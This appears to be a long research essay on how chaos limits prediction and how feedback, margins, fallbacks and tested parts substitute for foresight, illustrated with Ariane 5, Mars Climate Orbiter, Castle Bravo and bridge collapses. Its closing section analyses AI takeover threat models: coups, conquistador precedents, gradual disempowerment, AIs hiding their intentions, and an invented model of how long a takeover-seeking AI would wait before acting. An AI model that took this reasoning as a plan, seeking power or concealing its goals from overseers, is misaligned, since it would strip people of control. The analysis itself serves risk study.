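AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the result to stories in which a superintelligence says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends in human extinction. It calls such plans ridiculous because something chaotic would break the chain. It also argues that an AI probably couldn't manipulate people by testing messages on simulated copies of their brains, since chaos in neurons typically magnifies errors in less than a second. That seems right about exact copies, but con artists manipulate people without simulating their brains.

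Heninger and Johnson think intelligence is still useful despite chaos. A planner can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as the average rainfall in May, although in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that humans aided by specialised AI could compete with a superintelligence, because detailed prediction helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. AI Impacts thinks this conclusion is unlikely to be true, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

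Critics have made three main replies to the pinball argument. One is that good players score highly without predicting chaotic bounces, by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that returns it to the flippers. Heninger describes this strategy himself, but he also writes that without prediction a player cannot plan to do consistently well. His calculation sets a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict the ball's path among the disks, but it doesn't set one on the score.

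Another reply is that control can replace prediction. A pinball player who could add flippers or steer the ball with a magnet would not need to predict where it would otherwise go. The rules of pinball forbid this, but planners elsewhere may be able to change the system they face.

The last reply is that an adversary needs only enough foresight to win. Someone who can place the ball to within a millimetre can foresee about two bounces, so a better player could foresee many more before reaching the limit of 12. This is a good answer where the contest depends on who predicts further, but a plan that requires 15 bounces of foresight will fail however poorly the other side predicts.

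### How feedback works

*Feedback* means observing the results of an action while carrying it out and correcting the action accordingly. Åström writes in *The Feedback Amplifier* that feedback can, among other things, make good systems from bad components and stabilise unstable ones.

Suppose a drone is 1 metre off course and the error grows by 20% every second. Without correction, the error reaches 1.2²⁰, or about 38 metres, after 20 seconds. If the drone instead measures its error every second and removes half of it, the error shrinks by 40% a second and is less than a tenth of a millimetre after 20 seconds.

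Gusts of wind could also push the drone up to 1 metre further off course each second. Without corrections, the error could then reach 225 metres after 20 seconds, but corrections keep it within 2.5 metres even though the drone doesn't predict any of the gusts.

Feedback lets a controller gather information as it goes instead of needing it all at the start. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that if errors multiply by λ at each step, a controller needs at least log₂ λ bits of information per step to contain them. The minimum is 0.26 bits a second for the drone and 2.3 bits a bounce for the pinball. Measuring the ball's starting position to the width of an atom provides about 28 bits, which run out by the twelfth bounce. A player who could observe and nudge the ball between bounces could in principle keep it among the disks indefinitely with slightly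 more than 2.3 new bits per bounce.

AI Impacts accepts that people might be controllable even if they are not predictable. The controller would have to provide inputs of the same kind as the disturbances, faster than errors grow. Controlling the weather, for example, would require new adjustments every day. A planner therefore soon loses control of a chaotic system if contact with it is cut off.

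### When feedback fails

Feedback requires timely observations. The table shows how large the drone's error can get when its readings arrive late, even if it perfectly cancels everything it has seen.

| Delay | Largest error |
|---|---|
| None | 1 metre |
| 5 seconds | 10 metres |
| 10 seconds | 32 metres |
| 20 seconds | 225 metres |

To do even this well, the drone has to work out how its error has grown since the last reading and how its recent corrections have changed it. A simpler drone that subtracts a fixed share of the last error it measured would lose control at a delay of 5 seconds, whatever the share. So with a long delay, feedback again depends on a good world model.

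Most people can balance a long stick on one hand but not a very short one, because a stick a quarter as long tips over twice as fast. The engineer Gunter Stein (2003) assumes that people can respond usefully to movements of up to about two cycles a second, and calculates that balancing becomes much harder when the stick is shorter than about 45 centimetres.

The planner also needs spare capacity. If the drone can correct its position by at most 2 metres a second, it can't recover from an error of more than 10 metres even in still air, because an error that large grows by more than 2 metres a second. A system can therefore look stable for years and then fail after one unusually large disturbance.

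A controller also has to know roughly what its corrections will do. Suppose it tries to cancel the whole error, but each correction may be too strong or too weak by a fraction δ. That fraction of the error remains and then grows by the factor *g*, so errors shrink only if *g*δ is less than 1. The drone could misjudge its corrections by up to 83%, but someone steering the pinball could misjudge them by only up to 20%. *Stabilization of uncertain systems using quantized and lossy observations* (2015) finds that a less certain model requires more data, and that beyond a certain level of uncertainty no amount of data is enough. Feedback can make up for a poor model, but much less when errors grow quickly.

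Even good feedback can leave rare, very large errors. Suppose the pinball player misses one observation in ten. Five misses in a row happen about once in 100,000 tries, but the error can then grow 3,125-fold. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that, for many kinds of noisy channel, the errors have a heavy tail when a controller stabilises an unstable process over that channel. Long periods without a surprise are then weak evidence that the next surprise will be small.

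Some actions can't be corrected once they are taken. A company can't recall a secret it has published, and a farmer can't change crops halfway through the season. Feedback also fails if the planner can't see that something is wrong. A drone whose position sensor is off by 10 metres will miss its target by 10 metres and record no error. An opponent may also hide a failure deliberately, as when a defender detects an intruder but lets them continue in order to watch what they do.

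### When short forecasts are enough

In *Prediction* (2018, published in an economics journal in 2021), Millner and Heyen ask how far ahead a planner needs to see if it can change its decision as it goes. In their model, the best choice shifts over time, and the planner loses more the further its choice is from the best one. Each change also adds a loss that rises with the square of its size, so one large change adds more loss than several small ones with the same total. This should favour forecasts that give early warning.

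In Millner and Heyen's model, a planner can divide a fixed total of forecasting accuracy between the near and distant future. The planner puts most of it into forecasts one to four steps ahead and very little into those more than ten steps ahead, even when changing course is very expensive. This is because a good short forecast can correct a poor long one as the date gets closer. If the analysis ignores this correction, long forecasts often look more valuable than short ones.

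The paper's result shows that the ability to adjust reduces the need for foresight, but it does not directly measure whether forecasting or control is worth more, because the comparison is between near and distant forecasts. The paper excludes one-off decisions such as planting, for which long forecasts remain valuable, and warns that the model is less suited to planners whose actions strongly affect their surroundings. The model also has no ruinous losses, so the planner always survives to adjust again. Long forecasts would be more useful to a planner that might not survive its first mistake.

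### Robust routes, margins, information and fallbacks

A planner that can't rely on feedback can manage with less prediction in other ways. Suppose a truck has to take medicine to a town. The mountain pass takes 4 hours and has a 70% chance of being open. If the driver finds it closed at the top, going back and taking the coast road makes the trip 12 hours in total. The coast road alone takes 6 hours and never closes. The driver could also wait half an hour for a report on the pass, or stop for 6 minutes at a lookout an hour up the road and turn back there if necessary.

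| Plan | Pass open | Pass closed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight over the pass | 4 hours | 12 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Take the coast road | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Wait for the report | 4.5 hours | 6.5 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Stop at the lookout | 4.1 hours | 8.1 hours | 5.3 hours |

**A robust route** works under many outcomes. The coast road takes 6 hours whether or not the pass is open, so the driver doesn't need to estimate the chance of a closure. Robust routes are especially useful in new conditions, where such estimates are least reliable.

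A **margin** is room for error. If the medicine keeps for 7 hours and the coast road takes 6, the margin is one hour. To choose a margin, planners need to know how large errors tend to be. If errors are normally distributed, a margin of two standard deviations fails about 2% of the time. If errors are three times as large in new conditions, the same margin fails about 25% of the time.

**Information** is worth getting if it could change the decision and takes less time or money than the mistake it prevents. The report takes half an hour but gives the lowest average time. Engineers similarly get information by testing parts before using them. A planner can't always get information in advance, because some uncertainties resolve only when it acts.

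**A fallback** is another way to reach the goal, or at least to stop safely, if the first way fails. Turning back at the lookout saves almost 4 hours when the pass is closed, but the medicine would still arrive too late. A fallback has to be available in time and still work after the event that defeats the main plan. If the storm that closes the pass also floods the coast road, turning back at the lookout won't help.

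A better world model can make these precautions seem wasteful. A driver who is 99% sure the pass is open expects the trip to take 4.08 hours going straight over, 4.14 with a stop at the lookout, and 4.52 with the report. Skipping both precautions is then the fastest plan on average, and it will rarely fail if the 99% is right. If the true chance is still 70%, it is the slowest plan in the table.

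Aircraft designers have made a similar tradeoff. The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, promised better performance but was too unstable to fly without computer control. Military standards typically require an aircraft to stay stable even if its controls have twice the expected effect. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, reports that in one fast, low-altitude condition the X-29 could tolerate only about 1.8 times the expected effect. Stein recalled that design teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, though a short calculation would have shown that the aircraft was barely controllable to the required standard. Grauer finds a mistake in Stein's account of what limited the hardware but confirms the general point. Better control made a bolder design possible, but the developers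 had to relax the requirements and accept less margin than usual. The two X-29s made 374 test flights under NASA and the US Air Force.

### Choosing to stay in familiar conditions

A capable planner can make better predictions or attempt more, but it can also choose plans that keep it in conditions where its predictions are good. Professional pinball players do this, and so do airlines that cruise at the speeds of the 1960s. This is a third answer to the question whether greater intelligence reduces surprises or moves them.

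Greater intelligence should make it easier to find plans that reach the goal without leaving familiar conditions. If 1% of candidate plans do so, a planner that considers ten has about a 10% chance of finding at least one, while a planner that considers a thousand will almost certainly find one. But a longer search also finds more plans that only appear to stay within familiar conditions. The AI weather models trained without examples of strong tropical storms gave no sign that their forecasts were unreliable, and a planner with the same weakness would not know what to avoid. Even if a planner stays within familiar conditions, those conditions can change, as they did for LTCM.

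How much a planner loses by avoiding unfamiliar conditions depends on its goals. In the invented model of boldness, suppose a planner's capability rises from 1 to 4 but it keeps its old novelty of 1. If benefits level off with novelty *d* according to the formula 4 − 2/*d*, the planner gives up only 17% of the net gain available. If benefits keep rising in proportion to novelty, it gives up 56%. A planner with modest goals therefore loses little by avoiding unfamiliar conditions, but an ambitious one has a strong reason to enter them. Some goals can be reached only through unfamiliar conditions.

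A deadline can rule out the cautious option. If the medicine in the example keeps for only 5 hours, the coast road is too slow and no plan has more than a 70% chance of success. The driver may know exactly how risky the pass is and still have no safer option.

Rivals can have the same effect even when there is plenty of time. Suppose the town pays only the first truck to arrive. A driver who goes straight over the pass will beat a driver using any of the other three plans 70% of the time, even though that plan is the slowest on average. Each careful driver has a reason to drop the precautions, although deliveries would be faster on average if everyone kept them. A direct opponent can go further and block the familiar routes, leaving only the ones the planner knows least about.

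## Building something new from tested parts

If a goal can only be reached through unfamiliar conditions, a planner can still divide the plan into steps and test each one beforehand. The first Moon landing was new as a whole, but engineers had already tested most of the engines, computers and manoeuvres it relied on. The safety this provides depends on how reliable the steps are and whether they work the same way when combined.

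### What reliable steps add up to

If a plan has *n* steps that each work with probability *r*, and failures are independent, the whole plan works with probability *r*ⁿ. A plan with thirty steps works 74% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only 4% of the time if each is 90% reliable.

Retries make the plan much more reliable. If the planner can repeat a failed step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, then a step that works 90% of the time fails only when both attempts fail. That happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so each step is now 99% reliable, and the whole plan's chance of success is back to 74%.

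This changes if some failures have a cause that also makes the retry fail. The table assumes that the retry works 90% of the time when there is no such shared cause.

| Share of failures the retry can't fix | Each step works | All thirty steps work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 74% |
| One in five | 97.2% | 43% |
| Half | 94.5% | 18% |
| All | 90% | 4% |

Shared causes of failure often make backups less reliable than they seem, but they can make a plan with many steps more likely to succeed than multiplying the steps' success rates would suggest. If all thirty steps work in good weather and fail in bad weather, and the weather is good 90% of the time, the plan succeeds 90% of the time, instead of the 4% expected if the steps failed independently.

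Testers also need many trials to establish how reliable each step is, as RAND found for self-driving cars. Showing with 95% confidence that a step is at least 99% reliable takes about 300 tests without a failure.

### A familiar part in new conditions

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket carried two units that measured its orientation and movement, so that one could take over if the other failed. On its first flight, in June 1996, the backup unit shut down about 30 seconds after lift-off, and the active unit did the same 0.05 seconds later. The main computer processed the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data. It swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

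The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces both shutdowns to software carried over from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed below this limit during the 40 seconds of flight when the calculation was running, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. On Ariane 5, the calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Ariane 4 had needed it so that the countdown could resume quickly after a late hold, and the Board presumed it was kept because engineers were reluctant to change software that worked.

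The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they thought physical limits or a large margin made them safe. The second unit guarded against random hardware faults, but both units ran identical software and received much the same data, as in the bottom row of the table. The specification also required a unit to shut down after any such error, so both units shut down even though their hardware was working.

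The engineers knew what the new conditions would be, since they had planned the trajectory themselves. But the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification, and nobody tested the units against it. Engineers simulated the whole flight with software models in place of the real units, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

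### Sound parts that disagree

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter was due to enter orbit around Mars in September 1999. On the way, it regularly fired small thrusters to keep its flywheels from spinning too fast, and each firing slightly changed its path. One program on the ground calculated the size of each push, and another used the result to work out the spacecraft's course. The first program gave its results in pound-seconds, but the second treated them as newton-seconds and so underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45.

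Each of the two programs used for the Mars Climate Orbiter could have worked with a partner that used the same units, although one of them broke a written specification requiring metric units. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the software end to end. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected because sunlight on the lopsided solar panel kept turning the spacecraft. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the spacecraft daily, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

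Feedback could still have saved the mission. In April 1999 the navigators noticed that something was wrong with the thruster figures. But they could measure speed directly only along the line to Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly across it. They tried to resolve the discrepancy by email instead of using the formal system for reporting problems. The spacecraft was supposed to pass 226 kilometres from Mars at its closest, but estimates fell to 150–170 kilometres in the final week and to 110 an hour before arrival. It could survive at 80 kilometres, but it came within 57. The team had discussed a final course correction but had not prepared one.

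In SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, a NASA official blamed the checks that should have caught the error rather than the error itself. Other spacecraft had already entered orbit around Mars, so the conditions were not especially new.

### When the theory leaves something out

Testing parts separately is useful only with a theory of what they will do together. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The designers had not expected lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb's new fuel, to contribute much. During the explosion, fast neutrons produced extra tritium from it, which fed the fusion reaction.

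The scientists may have known about an important reaction but underestimated it. The usual account, given in *The BRAVO Test*, is that they missed it. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes a study published on the day of the test that estimated how readily fast neutrons make tritium from lithium-7. The estimate was about seven times too low, although it covered only one of the possible routes. By July Los Alamos had a new estimate, based mostly on measurements that already existed. More work on this one part might therefore have prevented the surprise.

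The yield was also less of a surprise to the people responsible for safety. According to *Castle Bravo* (2013), a US defence report, they asked the designers for an upper limit, and 11 days before the test the designers gave them a figure of 15 megatons. They planned to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most likely one. The report suggests that this caution may have prevented immediate deaths.

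But it did not protect people from the fallout, mainly because, according to the report, planners had the wrong model of the debris cloud. They assumed a column 15 miles wide, and expected whatever rose into the stratosphere to stay there until it was harmless. The 1952 Ivy Mike test had encouraged this view. It yielded 10.4 megatons, close to the design figure of 10, and researchers could account for only about 5% of its debris. Planners had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll before Mike, but afterwards they thought such evacuations unnecessary.

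For Bravo, the planners added margins for errors in their numbers, such as counting 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6, but they still assumed the same narrow column. The real cloud grew to about 100 miles across, a shape the margins did not allow for, and large particles soon fell out of it onto inhabited islands.

### First attempts that worked

The Trinity test of July 1945 was the first nuclear explosion. Scientists had practised the implosion with dummy cores and had set off about 100 tons of ordinary explosive to check their instruments. They could not rehearse the nuclear reaction, and their bets on the yield ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. The official figure, set later, was 21,000. They relied mainly on distance for safety, and the nearest shelters were about 9 kilometres away. Results from one of the last rehearsals suggested the bomb would fail, until the physicist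 Hans Bethe showed that the measurements could not distinguish a good implosion from a bad one. The bomb worked, but fallout drifted over ranches and towns that the army had not evacuated, surprising and harming some of the people there.

Before **Apollo 11** landed on the Moon in July 1969, Apollo 10 had flown a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Only the final descent, landing and take-off were new. The lander had a separate engine for take-off, which the crew could also have used to abandon the descent. During the descent, the computer became overloaded and raised alarms, but its software restarted and dropped less important jobs, whereas Ariane 5's units shut down. Earlier that month, controllers had wrongly called off a simulated landing because of a similar alarm, and had then listed the alarms that were safe to ignore. Neil Armstrong had to steer past a field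 of boulders and landed with less than a minute of hovering fuel left.

In August 2012, a rocket-powered crane lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars on cables. Engineers had tested the parachute in a wind tunnel, the radar on aircraft and the lowering mechanism on the ground. Tests had also led them to replace the original heat-shield material, which could have failed. But they could not rehearse the whole descent in Martian gravity and air. The rover landed roughly 2 kilometres from the centre of a target area about 20 kilometres long. It lost part of its wind sensor, probably to pebbles thrown up by the rockets.

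The James Webb Space Telescope launched in December 2021 on an Ariane 5, a rocket that had flown more than 100 times, and then unfolded over about two weeks. NASA had counted 344 single points of failure, any of which could have ruined the mission. If each had been 99% reliable, the chance of all of them working would have been only 3%. A 90% chance of success required each to be about 99.97% reliable. Engineers had practised unfolding the sunshield on the ground, and found tears in it after a trial in 2017, but they could not unfold the whole telescope in cold, weightless conditions. In space they could pause between most steps, and they did so when some motors ran warmer than expected and again when switches failed to confirm that the sunshield's covers had rolled up. Other sensors showed that the covers had.

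### Bridges and the thirty-year pattern

Success with one design can also encourage engineers to stretch it too far. The engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker argued in 1977 that several famous bridges collapsed because builders kept extending a proven type of bridge until an effect that had been too small to matter brought one down. Discover magazine lists the collapses as the Dee (1847), the Tay (1879), Quebec (1907), Tacoma Narrows (1940) and the West Gate (1970).

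The Tacoma Narrows bridge fits the explanation well. In the 1930s designers made suspension bridges ever more slender without allowing for how wind can move a light deck, and a 42-mile-per-hour wind destroyed the bridge. The engineer Henry Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004) that an inspector disliked the Dee bridge's design but approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The Tay bridge fits less well, since none of its spans was longer than those engineers had built elsewhere, and the head of the inquiry called it badly designed, built and maintained.

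The collapses came 28 to 33 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested that each new generation of engineers might forget the limits of the methods it inherited, but they acknowledged that the interval might be a coincidence. Brady reports in *The 30 year failure cycle* that they examined 143 accidents, which leaves many ways to pick out a few that look evenly spaced.

Petroski used the pattern to predict that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables attached directly to its towers, would fail catastrophically around 2000, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge Troubled Waters*. None had done so by 2004. Petroski instead counted two new footbridges, in Paris and London, as fitting the pattern because they had swayed and closed soon after opening. Their designers had not accounted for the sideways push of people's steps, which matches the proposed cause. But neither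 footbridge was cable-stayed, and neither collapsed. After a bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, he told Discover that 2007 might still be in the predicted range.

The evidence for a thirty-year cycle of bridge failures is weak, because a forecast is hard to prove wrong if a different type of bridge, a milder failure or a seven-year delay still counts as a match. The explanation that success hides a method's limits is more convincing, because it rests on what went wrong in each bridge and doesn't depend on the dates.

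### When testing the parts is enough

Testing parts works best when the tests include real conditions and the other parts involved. Ariane 5's units needed a test with the new trajectory, and the Mars orbiter's programs needed a test in which they exchanged data and the result was checked against a known answer. Backups need to fail for different reasons than the parts they back up. It also helps if the planner can stop after each step, as Webb's engineers could. Curiosity's descent took seven minutes, too short for engineers on Earth to help, so the spacecraft had to rely on margins and software prepared in advance.

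Some problems appear only when all the parts run together. The Soviet Union's N1 Moon rocket had thirty engines in its first stage, and engineers never fired them all together on the ground. All four launches failed between 1969 and 1972. On the third, the engines' combined exhaust helped make the rocket roll faster than its controls could correct.

A fair estimate of how often first attempts succeed would need a list of comparable attempts chosen without regard to their results. Famous cases aren't such a list, because investigators study disasters closely and people remember triumphs, but few hear about a new machine that worked adequately or a project that managers cancelled after poor tests.

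The *MPIAT summary*, from an independent review of NASA missions, covers successes as well as failures. Deep Space 1, launched in 1998, successfully tested many new technologies, including ion propulsion and software that let the spacecraft operate on its own. Mars Climate Orbiter, launched the same year, was lost because of a mistake over units. Engineers usually test the obviously new parts hardest, which may be why reused software and a unit conversion ruined two of the missions described here.

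## Whether an AI takeover would have to be unprecedented

A *takeover-scale action* is a course of action by which AI systems would gain lasting control over human societies. People would oppose it, whereas a Moon landing met no resistance and engineers could test most parts of it beforehand. If a takeover-scale action had to be unlike anything in history, even a very capable AI would depend on predictions that nobody had been able to check, and its plan might fail for reasons it did not foresee. But the AI would have centuries of records to learn from if the action could consist of things people have often done before.

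### Why it might have to be new

Nobody has ever gained control of the whole world, so we have no data on what happens when somebody comes close. An AI could practise separate skills, but it could rehearse the whole plan only in a simulation, which would contain any mistakes in the AI's model of how governments and several billion people respond. Practising on real people would teach it more, but could warn them.

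Opponents would adapt too. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's article argues that canceling out a small intervention takes much less intelligence than planning it, as long as opponents observe and correct quickly and the intervention doesn't disable them. Opponents can also make some decisions at random, which makes them harder to predict. An AI that failed might not get another opportunity, because people would probably shut it down or retrain it.

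*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that the Aztecs could have defeated the Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés if events had gone slightly differently, and suggests that humans might likewise defeat the first AIs that try to conquer them.

### One try for each side

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity must succeed at alignment (giving AI systems goals that are safe for people) on the first critical try. Researchers can experiment on AIs too weak to take over, but the results have to hold for one that is strong enough. If they don't, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.

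Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares an AI takeover to the Maginot Line, the forts France built along its borders before the Second World War. French generals expected the wooded Ardennes to delay a German army for at least three days, and probably a week, long enough to move troops there. The Germans got through faster, and France fell. France could have learned from losing many small battles, but it could not fight the whole war again.

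Yudkowsky adds that a way of correcting mistakes can itself fail. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive another update to fix the problem.

One reader asked Yudkowsky whether the same argument applies to an AI attempting a takeover, since that would suggest its first attempt will probably fail. Another replied that both sides in a war get only one try, and the winner just has to make fewer serious mistakes than the loser. Germany had only one chance to surprise France in the Ardennes, and it succeeded.

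The two problems are also alike in that tests may not show how the other side would behave in a real takeover attempt. Humans test AIs that can't yet take over, and an AI would have to test its methods on people who don't yet know they are resisting a takeover.

The AI might still have the advantage of choosing when to act. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people may not know when their first critical try is happening. A much stronger AI could also make larger errors and still succeed. But people might have powerful AI on their side. A commenter on the essay *The Problem* argues that if AIs about as capable as humans exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a very different world from ours. An AI that had learned mainly from records of the earlier world would then know less about its opponents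 than might be expected from the amount of data it had.

Having only one try doesn't make failure certain for humans or an AI. Carlsmith cites the Moon landing as a first try that worked. One reply to Yudkowsky argues that preparing with weaker AIs can substantially reduce the risk from stronger ones, depending partly on how similar the two are. An AI's chances of taking over would also depend on how closely its practice resembled the real attempt.

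### What the record of coups can teach

Persuasion, trade, espionage and the slow gathering of influence all have long histories, and an AI could study them in more detail than any person could. The record of coups is particularly useful because many failed. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded.

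AI could also make it easier for people to stage coups. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. It identifies three dangers: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most useful systems. Davidson and his co-authors point out that even dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate, a check that AI workers could remove.

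But past coups would also be a poor guide to a coup that doesn't need soldiers, because they often depended on whether soldiers expected other soldiers to join in. The steps might have familiar names but follow different patterns, like the tropical and non-tropical storms that caused errors in the AI weather models.

An AI might not have to organise a coup itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use other people to control it. This could make it very easy for AI systems to take power for themselves. There are precedents, such as the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors but also killed some of them and chose their successors.

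### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three examples of conquest to dispute the idea that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire in the 1530s with a similarly small force. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized ports that gave Portugal great power over trade in the Indian Ocean.

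Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large regions with only a modest advantage in technology and strategy, even if it is disunited and starts out knowing very little about them. He warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

If he is right about the lack of data, a planner can succeed without a good model of the whole undertaking. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which the conqueror starts small and gains allies from each victory for the next battle. He says native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Cortés therefore didn't need to foresee the whole campaign when he landed, since he could learn about local rivalries and exploit them as he went.

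The best known of several objections is that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a history textbook, smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital and contributed as much to the city's fall as military resources and strategy did. Kokotajlo at first added that his conclusion might apply only "in times of chaos and disruption", but withdrew this after reading three history books. He replies that disease did not help Afonso, and that an empire that lost 90% of its strength would still have been far larger than the Spanish force. His critics answer that a society that has lost most of its people may be unable to organise a defence, and that Afonso took mainly trading ports.

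The conquests could also reflect luck or the selection of successful cases. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the Spanish in Mexico were nearly wiped out several times, and estimates that six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas and starved. But he doubts that luck explains three such successes by people from the same small region within a few decades.

Kokotajlo explains the conquests partly by the conquerors' experience. The Portuguese had been capturing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés's method of taking the emperor hostage. The conquests were therefore less novel to the conquerors than to the people they conquered. Kokotajlo grants that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but he suggests that greater intelligence might have the same benefits.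 The three cases can't test that suggestion, because all three conquerors had relevant experience.

Generalizing from a region to the world is also an extrapolation. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk estimates that large premodern empires seldom grew far beyond 60 million people, and that the Mongol Empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation. An AI with modern communications might be able to hold a much larger area together, but we can't tell from premodern empires whether it would.

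### Sudden and gradual scenarios

A takeover could be a single coordinated strike or a long series of small changes. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AIs might be able to disempower people. One AI might succeed alone, or several might succeed by coordinating. Several might also seek power separately, with the combined effect of disempowering people over either a short or a long period. He thinks people have a better chance of preventing the slow version, because they have more time to notice and correct each case.

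*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses a gradual takeover by humans, in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Each step might look like ordinary politics.

We can compare sudden and gradual plans by asking four questions about how useful past experience would be.

| Question | Sudden plan | Gradual plan |
|---|---|---|
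| Can the AI try the steps separately? | It can practise skills, but not the combination | Mostly |
| Can it survive a failure? | Probably not | Usually, early on |
| Does each step leave the next one's conditions unchanged? | No | Only for a while |
| Do opponents react to the sum of the steps? | Yes, once they notice | Perhaps not until late |

The parts of a sudden takeover plan would run together for the first time during the actual attempt, as the N1 rocket's thirty engines did at its first launch. The early steps would also disrupt the conditions in which the AI had to carry out the later ones. An AI with an enormous advantage might succeed anyway, but historical precedent would give it little reason for confidence.

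A gradual takeover plan allows more learning. An AI that manages purchasing for companies could lose one contract and do better on the next, without anyone seeing the loss as a failed takeover. But as changes accumulate, its experience could become outdated, much as Long-Term Capital Management's did. People's reactions when AI systems make 5% of important decisions may be a poor guide to their reactions at 60%.

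Opponents may also tolerate each step until they see where the series is leading. Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and took over Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938, all without a war. After Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, Britain and France promised to defend Poland, and they declared war when Germany invaded it in September. The earlier steps had given Hitler evidence that his opponents would back down, but by 1939 Britain and France were reacting to the whole series. Easy successes early in a gradual plan can therefore make the planner overconfident.

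Humans might gradually lose control to AI without anyone planning it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence as AI replaces their work, because institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to serve them. With no plan that a surprise could upset, the lack of precedent doesn't protect people, and it may even make them slower to recognise the danger.

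EleutherAI, an AI research group, models takeover risk by tracking the share of AI systems that are uncooperative. In good outcomes the share stays low permanently, while in bad ones it eventually rises. The group notes that people can learn from experience, but that scheming AIs may deny them that experience by hiding their intentions. If they do, a long, quiet period would be weak evidence of safety.

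### When an AI would act

A patient AI could wait until its uncertainty was small. It could collect data and test parts of its plan while people gave it more responsibility. But its developers might replace it in the meantime, or a rival might act first.

In an invented example, an AI that attempts a takeover immediately has a 20% chance of success, and each year of waiting halves its chance of failure. The AI cares only about a successful takeover, but each year it waits, it risks permanently losing the opportunity. The table shows how many whole years it should wait.

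| Yearly chance of losing the opportunity | Best wait | Chance of success when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 years | 97.5% |
| 10% | 3 years | 90% |
| 50% | 1 year | 60% |
| 80% | None | 20% |

The AI has the same abilities in every row, but its situation determines whether it acts with a good plan or a poor one. An AI that also valued a peaceful future would need better odds before it acted. For instance, if it expected peace to be worth 30% as much as a takeover, it would not attempt a takeover with a 20% chance of success.

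PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, argues in *AI takeover* that a takeover can happen only once, because the winner can stop others. It concludes that a rational superintelligence will try as soon as it is capable. But capability is a matter of degree, and an AI might be willing to act with a 20% chance of success or wait until it has a 97.5% chance. According to *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, Cortés also had to choose between acting early and waiting for better odds. European power in the Americas was growing, so a later expedition would have been safer, but another European might have led it.

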